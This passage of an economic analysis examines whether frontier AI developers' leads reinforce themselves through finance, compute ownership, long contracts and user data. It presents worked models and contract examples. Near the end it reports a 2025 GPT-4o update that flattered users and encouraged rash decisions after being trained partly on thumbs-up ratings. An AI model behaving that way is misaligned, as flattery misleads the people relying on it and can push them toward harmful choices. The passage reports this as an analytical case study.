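Those valuations help companies pay for their next models. A successful model brings in revenue, which persuades investors that later profits will be large. The higher the company's value, the less of it the owners must give up to raise a given sum. A company worth $2 trillion can raise $100 billion by selling 5% of its shares, while one worth $500 billion has to sell 20%. Because valuations depend on expectations as well as results, investors' belief that a company will win helps it raise the money it needs to win.

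Anthropic made an operating loss of more than $8 billion in 2025 (Almazora, 2026, *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*). In the first half of 2026 it had adjusted operating income of $1.62 billion and generated about $3.45 billion in cash after investment, Tully reports. Its official loss for those six months was $80 billion, but most of that came from revaluing notes that investors can exchange for shares. The notes had risen in value with the company, and the revaluation used no cash. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion. In October it filed to sell shares to the public (*Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026), which Tully expected to raise about $100 billion more.

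OpenAI depends more on outside money. In 2025 it had an operating loss of $20.92 billion, on revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, according to press reports of its audited accounts summarized in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. By August 2026 its revenue had reached an annual rate of more than $40 billion, still less than the $50 billion it has committed to compute this year.

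The loop did not protect OpenAI's lead over Anthropic. At the start of 2025, Anthropic's revenue was running at about $1 billion a year, far below OpenAI's. By the end of July 2026, it had reportedly reached $65 billion a year and overtaken OpenAI's. The loop gain was too low for OpenAI's financial lead to sustain itself against a rival with products that customers wanted and investors willing to back it. Korinek and Vipra report that Elon Musk's xAI had a model among the top three within 17 months of its founding, which they take as evidence that someone willing to spend enough could still enter.

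Both cases show that finance can help a challenger, but only one that can raise billions. In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, Hutcheson (2026) uses the example of Anthropic to argue that a shortage of finance is unlikely to immediately limit the growth of frontier compute. If so, extra money gives the leaders little advantage over one another, while smaller developers still cannot keep pace. In the podcast interview *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, the chip industry analyst Dylan Patel (2026) expects Anthropic and OpenAI to outbid everyone else for compute because they can earn more from each unit of it. This loop will probably produce a small group of very well funded developers whose order can still change.

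### What a bust would change

A loop driven by expectations can also reverse. On November 5, 2026, the Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy American share index, fell 5.5% to about 12% below its October record, as The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...*. Hernandez (2026), in *Everyone's Worried AI Will Kill Everything. The Giants Are Waiting*, put that week's losses at $2.5 trillion. An index of chip companies' shares fell further, losing a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...*.

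Developers set training budgets long in advance, so a few weeks of lower prices are weak evidence about them. Even without any revenue, Anthropic's $131 billion would cover its compute spending for more than three years at the third quarter's rate, or for about 15 months if that spending kept growing fourfold a year. OpenAI has less room to keep spending, since its compute bill exceeds its revenue and it has yet to sell shares to the public. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expects it to do so in 2027, when investors may be more cautious.

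Long contracts would make a longer slump dangerous even for Anthropic. Tully counts $630 billion in agreements for computing capacity and equipment, of which Anthropic cannot cancel 70%, or $441 billion. These are take-or-pay contracts, so Anthropic must pay for the capacity it reserves even if it doesn't use it. The $441 billion is more than six years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. If revenue stopped growing, payments for the compute that Anthropic reserved to stay ahead could force it to sell itself.

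Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, warns of this kind of outcome in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026). He argues that a crash like those of the railroads could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argues that the largest technology companies can survive losses that others cannot. Hernandez compares the moment to the early smartphone market, which Palm and BlackBerry led until Apple arrived. On that view, a bust would entrench today's giants, and some of the early leaders in AI would be among its victims.

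American railroads had three booms and busts between 1869 and 1896, as Fortune (2026) recounts, and annual construction spending peaked at nearly 5% of GDP. The industry consolidated after the Panic of 1873, and by the early 1900s seven financial groups controlled two-thirds of the country's track, according to Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*. That history supports the direction of the change Wheeler describes more than its speed, because consolidation took about three decades and more than one crash. Railroad buyers also acquired track that would last for decades, whereas an AI developer's models and chips lose value within a few years.

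More recent evidence suggests that large companies will absorb weaker developers. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection AI, a chatbot developer, and paid it $650 million for a license. Amazon and Google made similar deals with the startups Adept and Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra think the rising cost of frontier models played an important part in these deals. All three took place during a boom, when struggling developers had better alternatives than they would in a crash.

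A bust would also make entry cheaper, since failed projects would leave behind chips, data centers and unemployed engineers. Princeton CITP adds that open-weight models could survive a crash and give later companies something to build on. In the Cournot example with m = 10 and an entry cost of 1, halving m reduces the number of firms from nine to four, and the entry cost would have to fall by three-quarters to bring the number back to nine. Regulators would have little time to wait for costs to fall, because blocking a nearly bankrupt developer's sale to a larger rival may only cause it to close.

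## Does owning computing capacity make a lead reinforce itself?

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the compute they use, mostly from cloud companies that also develop their own AI models. If owning compute strengthens a lead, those cloud companies benefit first, and OpenAI and Anthropic benefit only as far as their contracts allow.

### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to estimates by Epoch AI. Google alone held about 25%, equivalent to roughly 5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, the usual unit for comparing AI chips. Most of Google's capacity is in TPUs, the AI chips it designs for itself. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), although that figure excludes smuggled chips and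 computing they rent abroad.

The companies that use the most compute for frontier AI are not always the ones that own the most. Epoch AI has estimated how much compute five leading developers had available in December 2025.

| Developer | H100 equivalents, with 90% range | Main sources |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19) | Rented from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55) | Google's own chips |
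| Anthropic | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72) | Rented from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64) | Meta's own chips, plus some rented ones |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million (0.55–0.70) | Its own data centers, mainly in Memphis |

The ranges are wide enough that DeepMind may have had more compute than OpenAI. Google owned about three times as much compute as OpenAI used, but about half of Google's AI compute goes to its cloud business, and DeepMind shares the rest with search, advertising and other products. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) concludes that the five developers together probably used less than half of the world's working AI compute. A well-funded newcomer could still have bid for much of the rest.

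### What the owners are spending

In February 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft planned about $650 billion of capital spending for the year (Bloomberg Government, *Big Tech to Spend $650 Billion This Year as AI Race Intensifies*, 2026). By the end of July, the expected total for big technology companies was $745 billion (Morales, *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure*, 2026). Amazon's budget alone is $220 billion (The Next Web, *Big Tech holds nearly $2.4 trillion in spending commitments for AI*).

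Their commitments for later years are even larger. Those four companies and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion by late October, according to a Bloomberg count summarized in Stanciuc's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (2026). Alphabet accounts for over $1 trillion, nearly eight times its level a year earlier, and Meta for over $800 billion. Leases that have yet to begin make up $1.3 trillion of the total. They came to $1.09 trillion in early August, according to Reuters' *AI data-centre race builds $1 trillion lease burden for Big Tech* (2026).

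The $3 trillion includes items unrelated to AI, such as hardware at Meta and content deals at Alphabet and Amazon, so it is not a measure of AI spending. It also combines orders due soon with leases that run for as long as 30 years, and each company reports its commitments differently. Even so, the spending is heavy enough that Alphabet and Meta now invest more cash than their operations bring in, which makes their free cash flow negative.

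### Does each link of the loop hold?

In theory, more computing capacity reinforces a developer's lead by letting it run more experiments and serve more customers. Better models and more customers bring in revenue, which pays for more capacity. Bigger buyers also get better terms from suppliers, which makes it easier to add capacity.

More computing capacity helps a developer build better models, but the link is loose. OpenAI split its 2025 compute about equally between research and development and inference, after giving research a larger share in 2024. Anthropic spent most of its 2025 compute budget on research and training. Both therefore had large research fleets, as did Google and Meta. Yet in May 2026 Epoch AI judged that DeepMind trailed OpenAI and Anthropic at coding with AI agents, and described Meta as spending heavily to catch up. Anthropic began 2026 with about two-thirds of OpenAI's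 compute and had reportedly overtaken OpenAI in revenue by the end of July. A developer seems to need something like a million H100 equivalents to compete at the top, but beyond that, having more has not determined which developers lead.

Serving customers also takes chips away from research. A developer whose popularity doubles overnight has to find capacity for its new users before their payments can fund more. The price it will pay gives some idea of what that capacity is worth. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. It then agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of Colossus 1, one of xAI's data centers, and part of Colossus 2. That maximum is more than double the $6.8 billion it reportedly spent on all its cloud computing in 2025.

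Revenue turns into capacity quickly. Anthropic reportedly doubled its quarterly compute spending, from about $3 billion to $6 billion, between the first and second quarters of 2026. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's roughly tripled in 2025. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their use every year while the world total triples. They would then have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. At that point they could grow only as fast as the industry can build. Epoch AI calculates that continuing to quadruple would then require capital spending, already close to $1 trillion a year, to more than double annually. This part of the loop can therefore concentrate compute for a few years before it has to slow down.

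The evidence is mixed on whether larger buyers get better terms. The five hyperscalers, the companies with the largest data centers, provided about half of Nvidia's revenue from its flagship AI chips in 2023–2025, according to Epoch AI. Nvidia's 75% margin suggests that even these buyers have had limited bargaining power. Google pays less for computing by designing its own chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that an hour on Google's latest TPU costs 44% less than an hour on a comparable Nvidia chip. DeepMind also pays no profit margin to an outside cloud company, so its cost may be under $1 per H100-equivalent hour, less than half what a cloud customer pays for Nvidia chips.

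Large companies also get capacity sooner. A data center builder can borrow against a long lease signed by a company with a strong credit rating and start work before that company has paid anything, as Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026) explains. A power company could likewise borrow against a long purchase agreement. The same contract signed by a startup would support a much smaller loan, if any.

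### How a contract can keep rivals out

Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton showed in *Contracts as a Barrier to Entry* (1987) how a long contract can exclude a more efficient competitor even though both parties sign it willingly.

In a simple example, a developer values an hour on a chip at $4, and its cloud company can supply the hour at a cost of $2. A new supplier may arrive later, with a cost equally likely to fall anywhere between $0 and $4. Without a contract, the newcomer wins the sale whenever its cost is below $2, which happens half the time, and charges just under $2. The rest of the time, the cloud company charges the full $4. On average, the developer and the cloud company each gain $1.

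Suppose the cloud company and the developer sign a contract before the newcomer arrives, with a price of $3 and a breakup fee of $2. To win the developer away, the newcomer must now charge $1 or less. The developer pays $3 in total whether it stays or leaves, so it still gains $1 and has no reason to refuse the contract. The cloud company earns $1 if the developer stays and $2 if it leaves. The newcomer wins only when its cost is below $1, which happens a quarter of the time, so the cloud company earns $1.25 on average. A newcomer with a cost of $1.50 stays out of the market, even though it could supply the hour for less than the cloud company can.

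Economists of the Chicago school had doubted that such exclusion could be profitable, because the seller would have to compensate the buyer for giving up cheaper supplies. In Aghion and Bolton's model, the newcomer funds that compensation by cutting its price to cover the fee. In *Contracts as a Barrier to Entry in Markets with Nonpivotal Buyers*, Bedre-Defolie and Biglaiser (2017) studied markets in which no single buyer's choice determines whether a newcomer can survive. They found that breakup fees can shut out a newcomer however large its cost advantage, and that banning the fees would benefit consumers.

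A take-or-pay contract charges a developer for reserved computing capacity whether or not it uses it, which has the same effect as a breakup fee equal to the full price. A developer that already owes $3 for an hour saves nothing by going elsewhere, so a new supplier would have to offer that hour for free. But the contract covers only the capacity it reserves. OpenAI's compute quadrupled in 2025, so contracts for everything it used at the start of the year would have covered only about a quarter of what it used at the end. Fast growth leaves new suppliers plenty of demand to compete for, and CoreWeave, which specializes in renting out AI chips, has signed up OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as customers. The risk of new suppliers being shut out rises if growth slows while existing contracts still have years to run.

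Aghion and Bolton's contract keeps out a rival supplier, but rival developers are more exposed to what the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman called raising rivals' costs. A large buyer can profit from buying more of an input than it needs if the higher price hurts its competitors more than it hurts the buyer. Long fixed-price contracts make this cheaper. For example, a leader might have 90,000 chips at a fixed price and rent another 10,000 on the open market, while a rival rents all of its 50,000 there. If the leader's extra demand raises the hourly price of a chip by 50 cents, the leader pays $5,000 more per hour and the rival $25,000 more.

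Rental prices for AI chips rose by about 30% in early 2026, and Epoch AI considers Anthropic and OpenAI the most likely cause. Both were serving fast-growing numbers of customers, which is enough to explain why they bought so much computing capacity without any plan to hurt competitors. A small developer's bill rises by the same amount whatever their motive.

### The deals of 2025 and 2026

Few developers publish full contract terms. Epoch AI has gathered what companies and the press have disclosed about several recent agreements.

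| Buyer | Supplier | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | CoreWeave | $14.2 billion through 2031 |
| Meta | Google | $10 billion over six years |
| Meta | Oracle | Reportedly $20 billion; length unknown |
| Meta | Nebius | $3 billion over five years |
| Anthropic | SpaceX | Up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 |
| Anthropic | Amazon | Several gigawatts over several years, with a target of 1 gigawatt of Amazon's Trainium chips in 2026 |
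| Anthropic | Google | Several gigawatts over several years |

Data centers that together draw one gigawatt of electricity provide a large amount of computing. OpenAI's total capacity at the end of 2025 was 1.9 gigawatts.

Many of these deals are between competitors. Google supplies Anthropic and Meta, which both compete with Google DeepMind, and has sold capacity to OpenAI since 2025. SpaceX rents computing capacity to Google and Anthropic. OpenAI added Amazon as a supplier in February 2026, even though Amazon is one of Anthropic's main backers. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, Anthropic has also planned to buy a large number of its own TPUs, which would make it less dependent on the companies that rent it capacity.

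### Investments that return as purchases

Some suppliers also finance their customers. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law, used its legal powers to obtain internal documents about the three largest such arrangements. It published the results in a January 2025 staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*. Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, Amazon $8 billion in Anthropic, and Google $2.55 billion in Anthropic. In return, Anthropic had promised to spend at least $4 billion on Amazon's cloud and at least $3 billion on Google's, and OpenAI had promised to spend an unspecified number of billions on Microsoft's.

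FTC staff used the term "circular spending" for arrangements in which a cloud company invests in a developer that spends the money on the investor's cloud services. Suppose a developer receives $4 billion and spends all of it this way. If the services cost $2 billion to provide, the investor has acquired a $4 billion stake for $2 billion. It can also report $4 billion in sales, though it supplied the money itself. One cloud company wrote that its risk was limited even if its partner ran out of money, because it could resell the capacity or use it internally. At least one investor had publicly described its investment and the cloud contract as separate decisions, but the documents suggested to FTC staff that several companies saw them as linked.

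The developers got money and discounted computing. Some of the discounts were much larger than certain advertised ones, though FTC staff could not tell how they compared with other private deals. The cloud companies got customers, shares of revenue, sensitive financial data and access to their partners' technology. At least one planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs. Such a partnership can help a developer pull ahead of smaller rivals while reducing its lead over its larger cloud partner.

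The report also contains the most direct evidence that big contracts crowd out small developers. In 2023, one cloud company wrote that it couldn't serve a growing number of startups that needed short bursts of computing but couldn't commit to long-term deals. According to another document, a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of scarce chips, which led to hoarding. Some developers waited months to rent AI chips that year.

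FTC staff described possible effects on competition but did not conclude that anyone had broken the law. *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), which Melissa Holyoak joined, dissents from part of the release and emphasizes AI's promise for growth and innovation. By August 2025, the law firm Troutman considered the report's significance under the new administration uncertain (*Cloud and Competition Policy*, 2025). Britain's competition authority had opened and closed inquiries into Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic.

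Part of the FTC's evidence is out of date. The documents date from September 2024 or earlier, when Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI has since signed with several of Microsoft's competitors, so the exclusivity ended once OpenAI had grown large enough to need more than one supplier. Technical obstacles to switching providers are harder to remove by negotiation. Changes to OpenAI's public code suggest that it was still moving its work to Microsoft's cloud 17 months after their first agreement. A developer that writes software for Amazon's or Google's chips can rent those chips only from the company that designed them.

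### What five years at a fixed price is worth

Suppose a developer reserves 100,000 chips for five years at $2.00 per chip-hour. Running them all year takes 876 million chip-hours and costs $1.75 billion. A newcomer needs the same capacity but rents it at the market price.

| Market price per chip-hour | Newcomer's annual bill | Developer's bill compared with newcomer's |
|---|---|---|
| $3.00 | $2.63 billion | 33% lower |
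| $2.00 | $1.75 billion | the same |
| $1.20 | $1.05 billion | 67% higher |

If a shortage puts the market price at $3.00, the contract protects the early leader by saving it $876 million a year, which it can spend on research or lower prices. If a glut puts the price at $1.20, the contract becomes a handicap because the leader pays $701 million a year more than the newcomer does.

H100 rental prices have recently both fallen and risen, so a long contract could have hurt or helped a developer. A one-year rental cost about $3 an hour in 2023 and a little over $2 in 2024. By August 2025, longer rentals cost about $1.30. These prices are not strictly comparable, because longer commitments are usually cheaper, but a developer that had locked in $3 for five years would have been paying more than twice the going rate. Anyone who signed at $1.30 in 2025 benefited when prices rose in early 2026.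 If H100 rents rose by the full 30%, to $1.69, the contract was 23% below the market price.

A reservation can also give a developer earlier access to chips, as well as a lower price. In 2023 a developer with a contract had chips while others waited, and the months it gained may have been worth more than any discount.

### Why the advantage wears off

Keeping a lead in chips requires constantly replacing them. By January 2026 the H100 brought in less than 10% of Nvidia's AI revenue and the newer B300 more than half, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Older chips still work, but their rent falls as better ones arrive. In August 2025 Nvidia's GB200 rented for $3.30 an hour, about two and a half times as much as an H100, and performed about two and a half times as many operations, so a given amount of computing cost about the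 same on either. Owners of H100s have to set rents that compete with the newest chips, and a developer with a long contract for H100s isn't protected from falling rents unless the contract lets it upgrade.

Cloud companies also have reasons to keep selling to rivals. A company that refuses to rent chips to a competing developer loses the rent. It gains only if its own models earn enough extra to make up for that, and they won't if the competitor rents from someone else. SpaceX rented its entire Colossus 1 data center to Anthropic, which suggests that it expected to earn more from the rent than from using the data center for its own models. Google profits from Anthropic both by renting it computing capacity and by owning shares in it.

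This restraint depends on developers having other suppliers. If every cloud company has sold all its capacity, a developer that loses its supplier cannot replace it, so a supplier could remove a rival from the frontier by refusing to renew its contract. Google and Amazon are in the best position to do this because they own chips, sell cloud services and develop models. The growing share of compute that five owners hold is therefore more worrying than the share that OpenAI or Anthropic uses.

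A glut would weaken the owners too. According to Bloomberg (2026), the spending planned for 2026 has no parallel since at least the telecommunications bubble of the 1990s. That boom left far more fiber-optic cable than anyone needed at the time, and later internet companies could use it cheaply. Stanciuc reports that the research firm Gartner has warned that much of the current spending on AI infrastructure may never pay off.

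## Do more users make better models?

Rival developers can rent chips from the same suppliers, but each sees only how people use its own models. Whether this gives the leader a strong data feedback loop depends on how much each extra user's data improves the model and on whether rivals can get something equally useful elsewhere.

### What developers can learn from users

A language model gets most of its general knowledge from text that people wrote for other purposes. User data mainly comes in later, when the developer trains the model to behave in useful ways.

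Ratings are the simplest kind of user feedback. A user clicks a thumbs-up or picks the better of two answers. The developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict these choices, then adjusts the main model so that its answers score higher. Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Echo* that a low score shows that people disliked an answer but not how to correct it.

Conversations show what people want help with. The developer can use people's questions as training prompts and look for signs of failure, such as a user rephrasing the same question. Most conversations don't clearly show whether the answers were good, so a person or another model has to judge the answers before they are useful for training.

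Corrected work is more informative. When a programmer rewrites a few lines that a model suggested, the final version shows what the model should have written, and the model's developer can train it to produce that version.

Records of AI agents list every step of a task, such as the files an agent opened and the commands it ran. If the developer can tell whether the task succeeded, it can train the model with reinforcement learning, which makes the steps in successful attempts more likely. On a job that lasts days or weeks, it is hard to tell which steps affected the outcome. Dong and colleagues leave that problem to future work.

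Contracts with business customers can prevent a developer from training on those customers' data. Lawfare, a website about law and national security, warns that a developer with enough market power could refuse access to its models unless customers accepted looser terms. Concern for its reputation might not deter the developer if customers depended on its models.

### A model of firms that learn from their customers

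Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, work out when such learning protects a leader. In their model, an incumbent and an entrant compete for the same customers over successive periods. Each firm's product has a basic value s, plus a further value f(N) that the firm adds by learning from the N periods in which it has already made sales. This added value rises with N until it reaches a ceiling.

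Customers are all alike and choose whichever product gives them more value net of its price, so one firm wins all of them in each period. Each sale also brings in data that will make the firm's product more valuable later, so a firm may be willing to sell below cost.

Let L be the average value that a firm would add through learning if it won every period from now on, with later periods counting for less:

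L = (1 − δ) × [f(N) + δ·f(N+1) + δ²·f(N+2) + …]

Here δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight of each period relative to the one before. Hagiu and Wright's condition for the entrant to win then simplifies to

s(entrant) + L(entrant) ≥ s(incumbent) + L(incumbent).

Suppose the basic products are equally good and the discount factor δ is 0.9. The incumbent has reached its ceiling, where learning adds 10. The entrant has no data, but it has a better way of learning, which would add 4 after one period, 8 after two, 12 after three and 16 from then on. Its discounted average is 12.4, more than the incumbent's 10, so it wins. At first it has to charge 10 less than the incumbent, which sells at cost. The entrant therefore loses 10 per customer in the first period, 6 in the second and 2 in the third. It then earns 2 in the fourth and 6 in every later period.

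If the entrant's learning curve had the same ceiling as the incumbent's and took as long to reach it, its average would be only 7.7, and it would need a basic product worth 2.3 more. Impatience also protects the incumbent. With δ at 0.5, the better learner's average falls to 3.8, and its early losses are no longer worth bearing.

When firms can set prices freely, the firm that creates more total value over time always wins in this model. Someone has to finance the early losses, as in Liebowitz and Margolis's bidding example. The result fails if both products must be free, because customers then compare the products as they are today, 10 against 0, and the entrant never gets started. This case matters because few consumers pay for AI assistants. An entrant can still offer more free use than the leader, however.

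Data may also bring no benefit until a firm has collected some minimum amount. Suppose a new training method lets both firms learn from less data. If neither has reached the minimum, the method helps the leader, which will start improving sooner. If both are already improving, it helps the follower, because the leader will soon reach its ceiling and stop pulling away.

### When learning creates a network effect

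In the example, a firm learns from all its customers and improves the product for everyone. Hagiu and Wright call this across-user learning. Within-user learning improves a product only for the person using it, as when a thermostat learns one household's habits.

The entrant wins under the same condition in both cases, but the winner earns less when learning is within-user. Customers who think ahead realize that the longer they stay, the more they will lose by leaving, so they demand a lower price at the start.

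If customers can switch freely between periods, a product needs both across-user and within-user learning to create a true network effect. With across-user learning alone, customers can use whichever product is better now and switch later. Other people's choices make no difference to them if the product has only within-user learning. When a product learns in both ways, customers who leave lose what it has learned about them, so they want to start with the product that other people will help to improve.

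Suppose two new assistants are free and δ is again 0.9. Learning from everyone eventually adds 3 to an assistant's value, and learning about one user adds 5 after a single period. If everyone expects one assistant to win, the other has to be better by 2.7 in every period to overcome that expectation. This required advantage is δ times the smaller of the two learning values, so it falls to zero if either kind of learning disappears. An assistant that trains on everyone's conversations and also remembers each user's projects therefore has a stronger defense than one that does only one of these.

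### When a laggard can buy what it lacks

In Hagiu and Wright's model, firms normally learn only from their own customers. *Market Power in Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2024), a survey of research on competition in AI, concludes that the persistence of market power will depend largely on whether firms can trade data. Selling data does not use it up, so in principle a laggard could buy a copy of whatever data it lacks.

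The leader may not want to sell its data. In slides from October 2024, Gans attributes this to a fear of creative destruction, in which newcomers displace established firms. Suppose a leader with exclusive data earns 10 and its rival nothing, but each would earn 3 if both had the data. The rival would pay at most 3, but the leader would lose 7 by selling. A publisher or hospital that doesn't sell AI models has no such reason to refuse. Laggards should therefore find it easier to buy books and medical records than another developer's chat logs.

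The form of the data also matters. *Is It AI or Data That Drives Market Power?* (Mihet, Gomes and Rishabh, 2025) models firms that need good AI to make sense of raw data. Without it, extra data has diminishing or even negative returns. Better AI therefore helps firms that already have a lot of data the most, while access to processed data lets weaker firms compete.

A developer can also spread knowledge by opening up its model. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, find that an incumbent's openness helps an entrant learn from its technology but also attracts users, whose data improves the incumbent's next model.

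### A claimed tipping point

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, claim to identify the point at which a data feedback loop turns a market of equals into a monopoly. In their model, a developer's stock of useful data, D, grows with the use of its models, Q, and shrinks as old data goes out of date:

change in D = ηQ − μD

Here η is the rate at which the developer turns use into data, and μ is the rate at which data loses value. Zhang and Zhang conclude that small leads fade if η/μ is below about 1.5 and grow into monopoly if it is higher. Their baseline ratio is 1.2, so small leads should fade in that case.

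Their condition for instability is

(ηQ / μD) × θ(1 − 1/N) × γ(1 − α) > δ₂

The middle factor measures how strongly customers respond to a better model. It is 1.875 in the baseline, where θ is 2.5 and there are N = 4 developers. The next factor measures how much capability extra data adds. It is 0.845 with γ at 1.3 and α at 0.35. On the right, δ₂ measures how quickly a model loses value when it falls behind, and is 0.6.

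The condition does not support the claimed threshold. It applies to a steady state, where the stock of data is constant and so ηQ equals μD. The first factor is then 1 for any η and μ, because a developer that gathers data twice as fast ends up with twice the stock. If use grew at a steady rate g, the factor would be 1 + g/μ, which still does not depend on η.

The remaining factors multiply to 1.58, well above 0.6. By this condition the baseline market is unstable, although the paper treats it as stable. The right-hand side is also doubtful, because Zhang and Zhang count δ₂ as a force that restores equality. δ₂ is a penalty on developers that fall behind, so it would widen the gap. Their simulations show a change near 1.5, but the formula cannot explain it, so 1.5 is a poor basis for their "precise guidance" on competition policy.

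The 1.58 makes more sense as a loop gain. If prices and computing are held constant, a developer whose model is 1% more capable gets 1.875% more use and therefore 1.875% more data. The extra data makes its model 1.58% more capable, so its lead grows.

That result depends on generous assumptions. Zhang and Zhang give compute a weight of 35% in making a model and assign the other 65% to data and "algorithmic overhead". All the data in their equations comes from users, whereas real developers also train on public text, purchased data and problems they generate themselves. If only a fifth of data's contribution came from users, the loop gain would be 0.32, and the lead would soon disappear. With customers this responsive, a 1% increase in user data would have to raise capability by at least 0.53% to sustain a lead. Even if user data had that large an effect while data was scarce, the effect would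 shrink as a developer approached the ceiling in Hagiu and Wright's model.

### What live use has added so far

Search engines have learned from users for much longer than chatbots have. In a 2018 study summarized by Hagiu and Wright, Schaefer and colleagues found that search results improve with more data on earlier searches and that personal information is particularly valuable. But an advantage in quality doesn't necessarily decide the market. Based on a later field experiment, Allcott and colleagues estimated that sharing Google's search data with Microsoft might have little effect on market shares.

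Having more users probably improves a search engine's results more for rare searches than for common ones. Suppose one search in ten million is about a particular rare disease. An engine with 100 million searches a day receives that search ten times a day, while one with a million receives it once every ten days. Both receive plenty of searches about the weather. Users of AI models also make both common and unusual requests, so a leader's extra data should help most with the unusual ones.

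The *Echo* study tested learning from corrected work in CodeBuddy, a programming tool made by the Chinese company Tencent. The tool suggests code where a programmer is typing. Dong and colleagues recorded the text before and after that point and waited until the programmer moved on. The code then between those two pieces of text was what the programmer had wanted. Another AI model shortened it to the length of a useful suggestion, and automatic checks removed faulty or unsafe examples. Dong and colleagues then trained the suggestion model on the remaining examples.

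| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions accepted, Tencent Cloud staff | 25.7% | 35.7% |
| Share of code written by the model, Tencent Cloud staff | 35.2% | 38.3% |
| Suggestions accepted, outside users | 25.0% | 37.6% |
| Share of code written by the model, outside users | 36.1% | 40.6% |

The gains among outside users are good evidence of across-user learning, because the training data came from Tencent Cloud's own staff. The acceptance rate probably exaggerates the improvement, because part of the training taught the model when to suggest nothing, which can raise the rate without producing more useful code. Among staff, acceptance rose by 39% relative to its starting level, while the share of code written by the model rose by only 9%. The staff figures also compare successive months rather than randomly assigned groups.

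The gains don't show that a larger user base would have helped. More than 10,000 people used the tool each day, making an average of 273 requests each, or about 2.7 million in total. The main training set contained 50,000 examples, equal to less than 2% of one day's requests. Dong and colleagues kept it at that size for five months while they improved how they selected and cleaned the data. If one request in ten yielded a usable example, a product with 200 equally active daily users could collect 50,000 in a little over nine days.

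Dong and colleagues did find that more data helped in a separate test on Python code. As they increased the number of examples from 30,000 to 200,000, the model's output matched reference answers more closely, with some exceptions, and the improvement did not level off. But 200,000 examples is a small number for a widely used product. The test shows why a newcomer with almost no users is at a disadvantage, but not whether 100 million users make a better model than 10 million.

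Tencent also didn't need its own frontier model to begin. It started from an open-weight DeepSeek model that is small by current standards, with 6.7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Dong and colleagues call learning from users a "strategic moat", but their results fit a modest entry barrier better than an advantage that keeps growing.

User data can also make a model worse. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and encouraged rash decisions, and it withdrew the update within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI traced the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together the changes had weakened the main signal that limited flattery. The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial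 with a small number of users, although some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off.

More ratings would not have solved this problem. Suppose 55% of people prefer a flattering answer to an honest one. A developer can measure that share to within about one percentage point with ten thousand ratings, and to within a tenth of a point with a million. The extra ratings make the estimate more precise but don't correct the preference for flattery. Ratings therefore have sharply diminishing returns, and a developer with fewer users but better judges may learn more.

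### What can replace users

Some tasks can be checked automatically. A developer can give a model a programming problem, have it write many solutions, run each one against a set of tests and reinforce the ones that pass. The same method works for mathematics problems with known answers. Dong and colleagues cite DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, as evidence that such training can greatly improve reasoning. Because this training needs a lot of computing but no customers, it favors developers with more compute over those with more user data.

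Developers can also generate synthetic data, which are artificial examples used in place of records of real events. *Taxonomizing Synthetic Data for Law* (Cofone, Strandburg and Tilmes, 2026) argues that the value of synthetic data depends on how well its makers understand what they are imitating. A simulation based on the rules of a game or the law of gravity can be reliable with little or no collected data. But synthetic data made with poor assumptions can mislead even if it is based on real records. The paper gives the example of a hiring program that Amazon trained on past applications, most of them from men. The program learned to penalize résumés that mentioned women's activities. To create the missing résumés of successful women, Amazon would have needed a sound idea of who succeeds in the job, which it had hoped to learn from the data.

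Developers can buy data too. *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*, from the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research group, argues that thriving data markets and open collections give developers enough training data, so access to data does not currently keep newcomers out. By contrast, *Layered Data Layered Power* (Radsch, 2026) argues that a company's own user records, licensed data, public data and synthetic data reinforce one another, and that power increasingly comes from setting the terms on which others can produce and use data.

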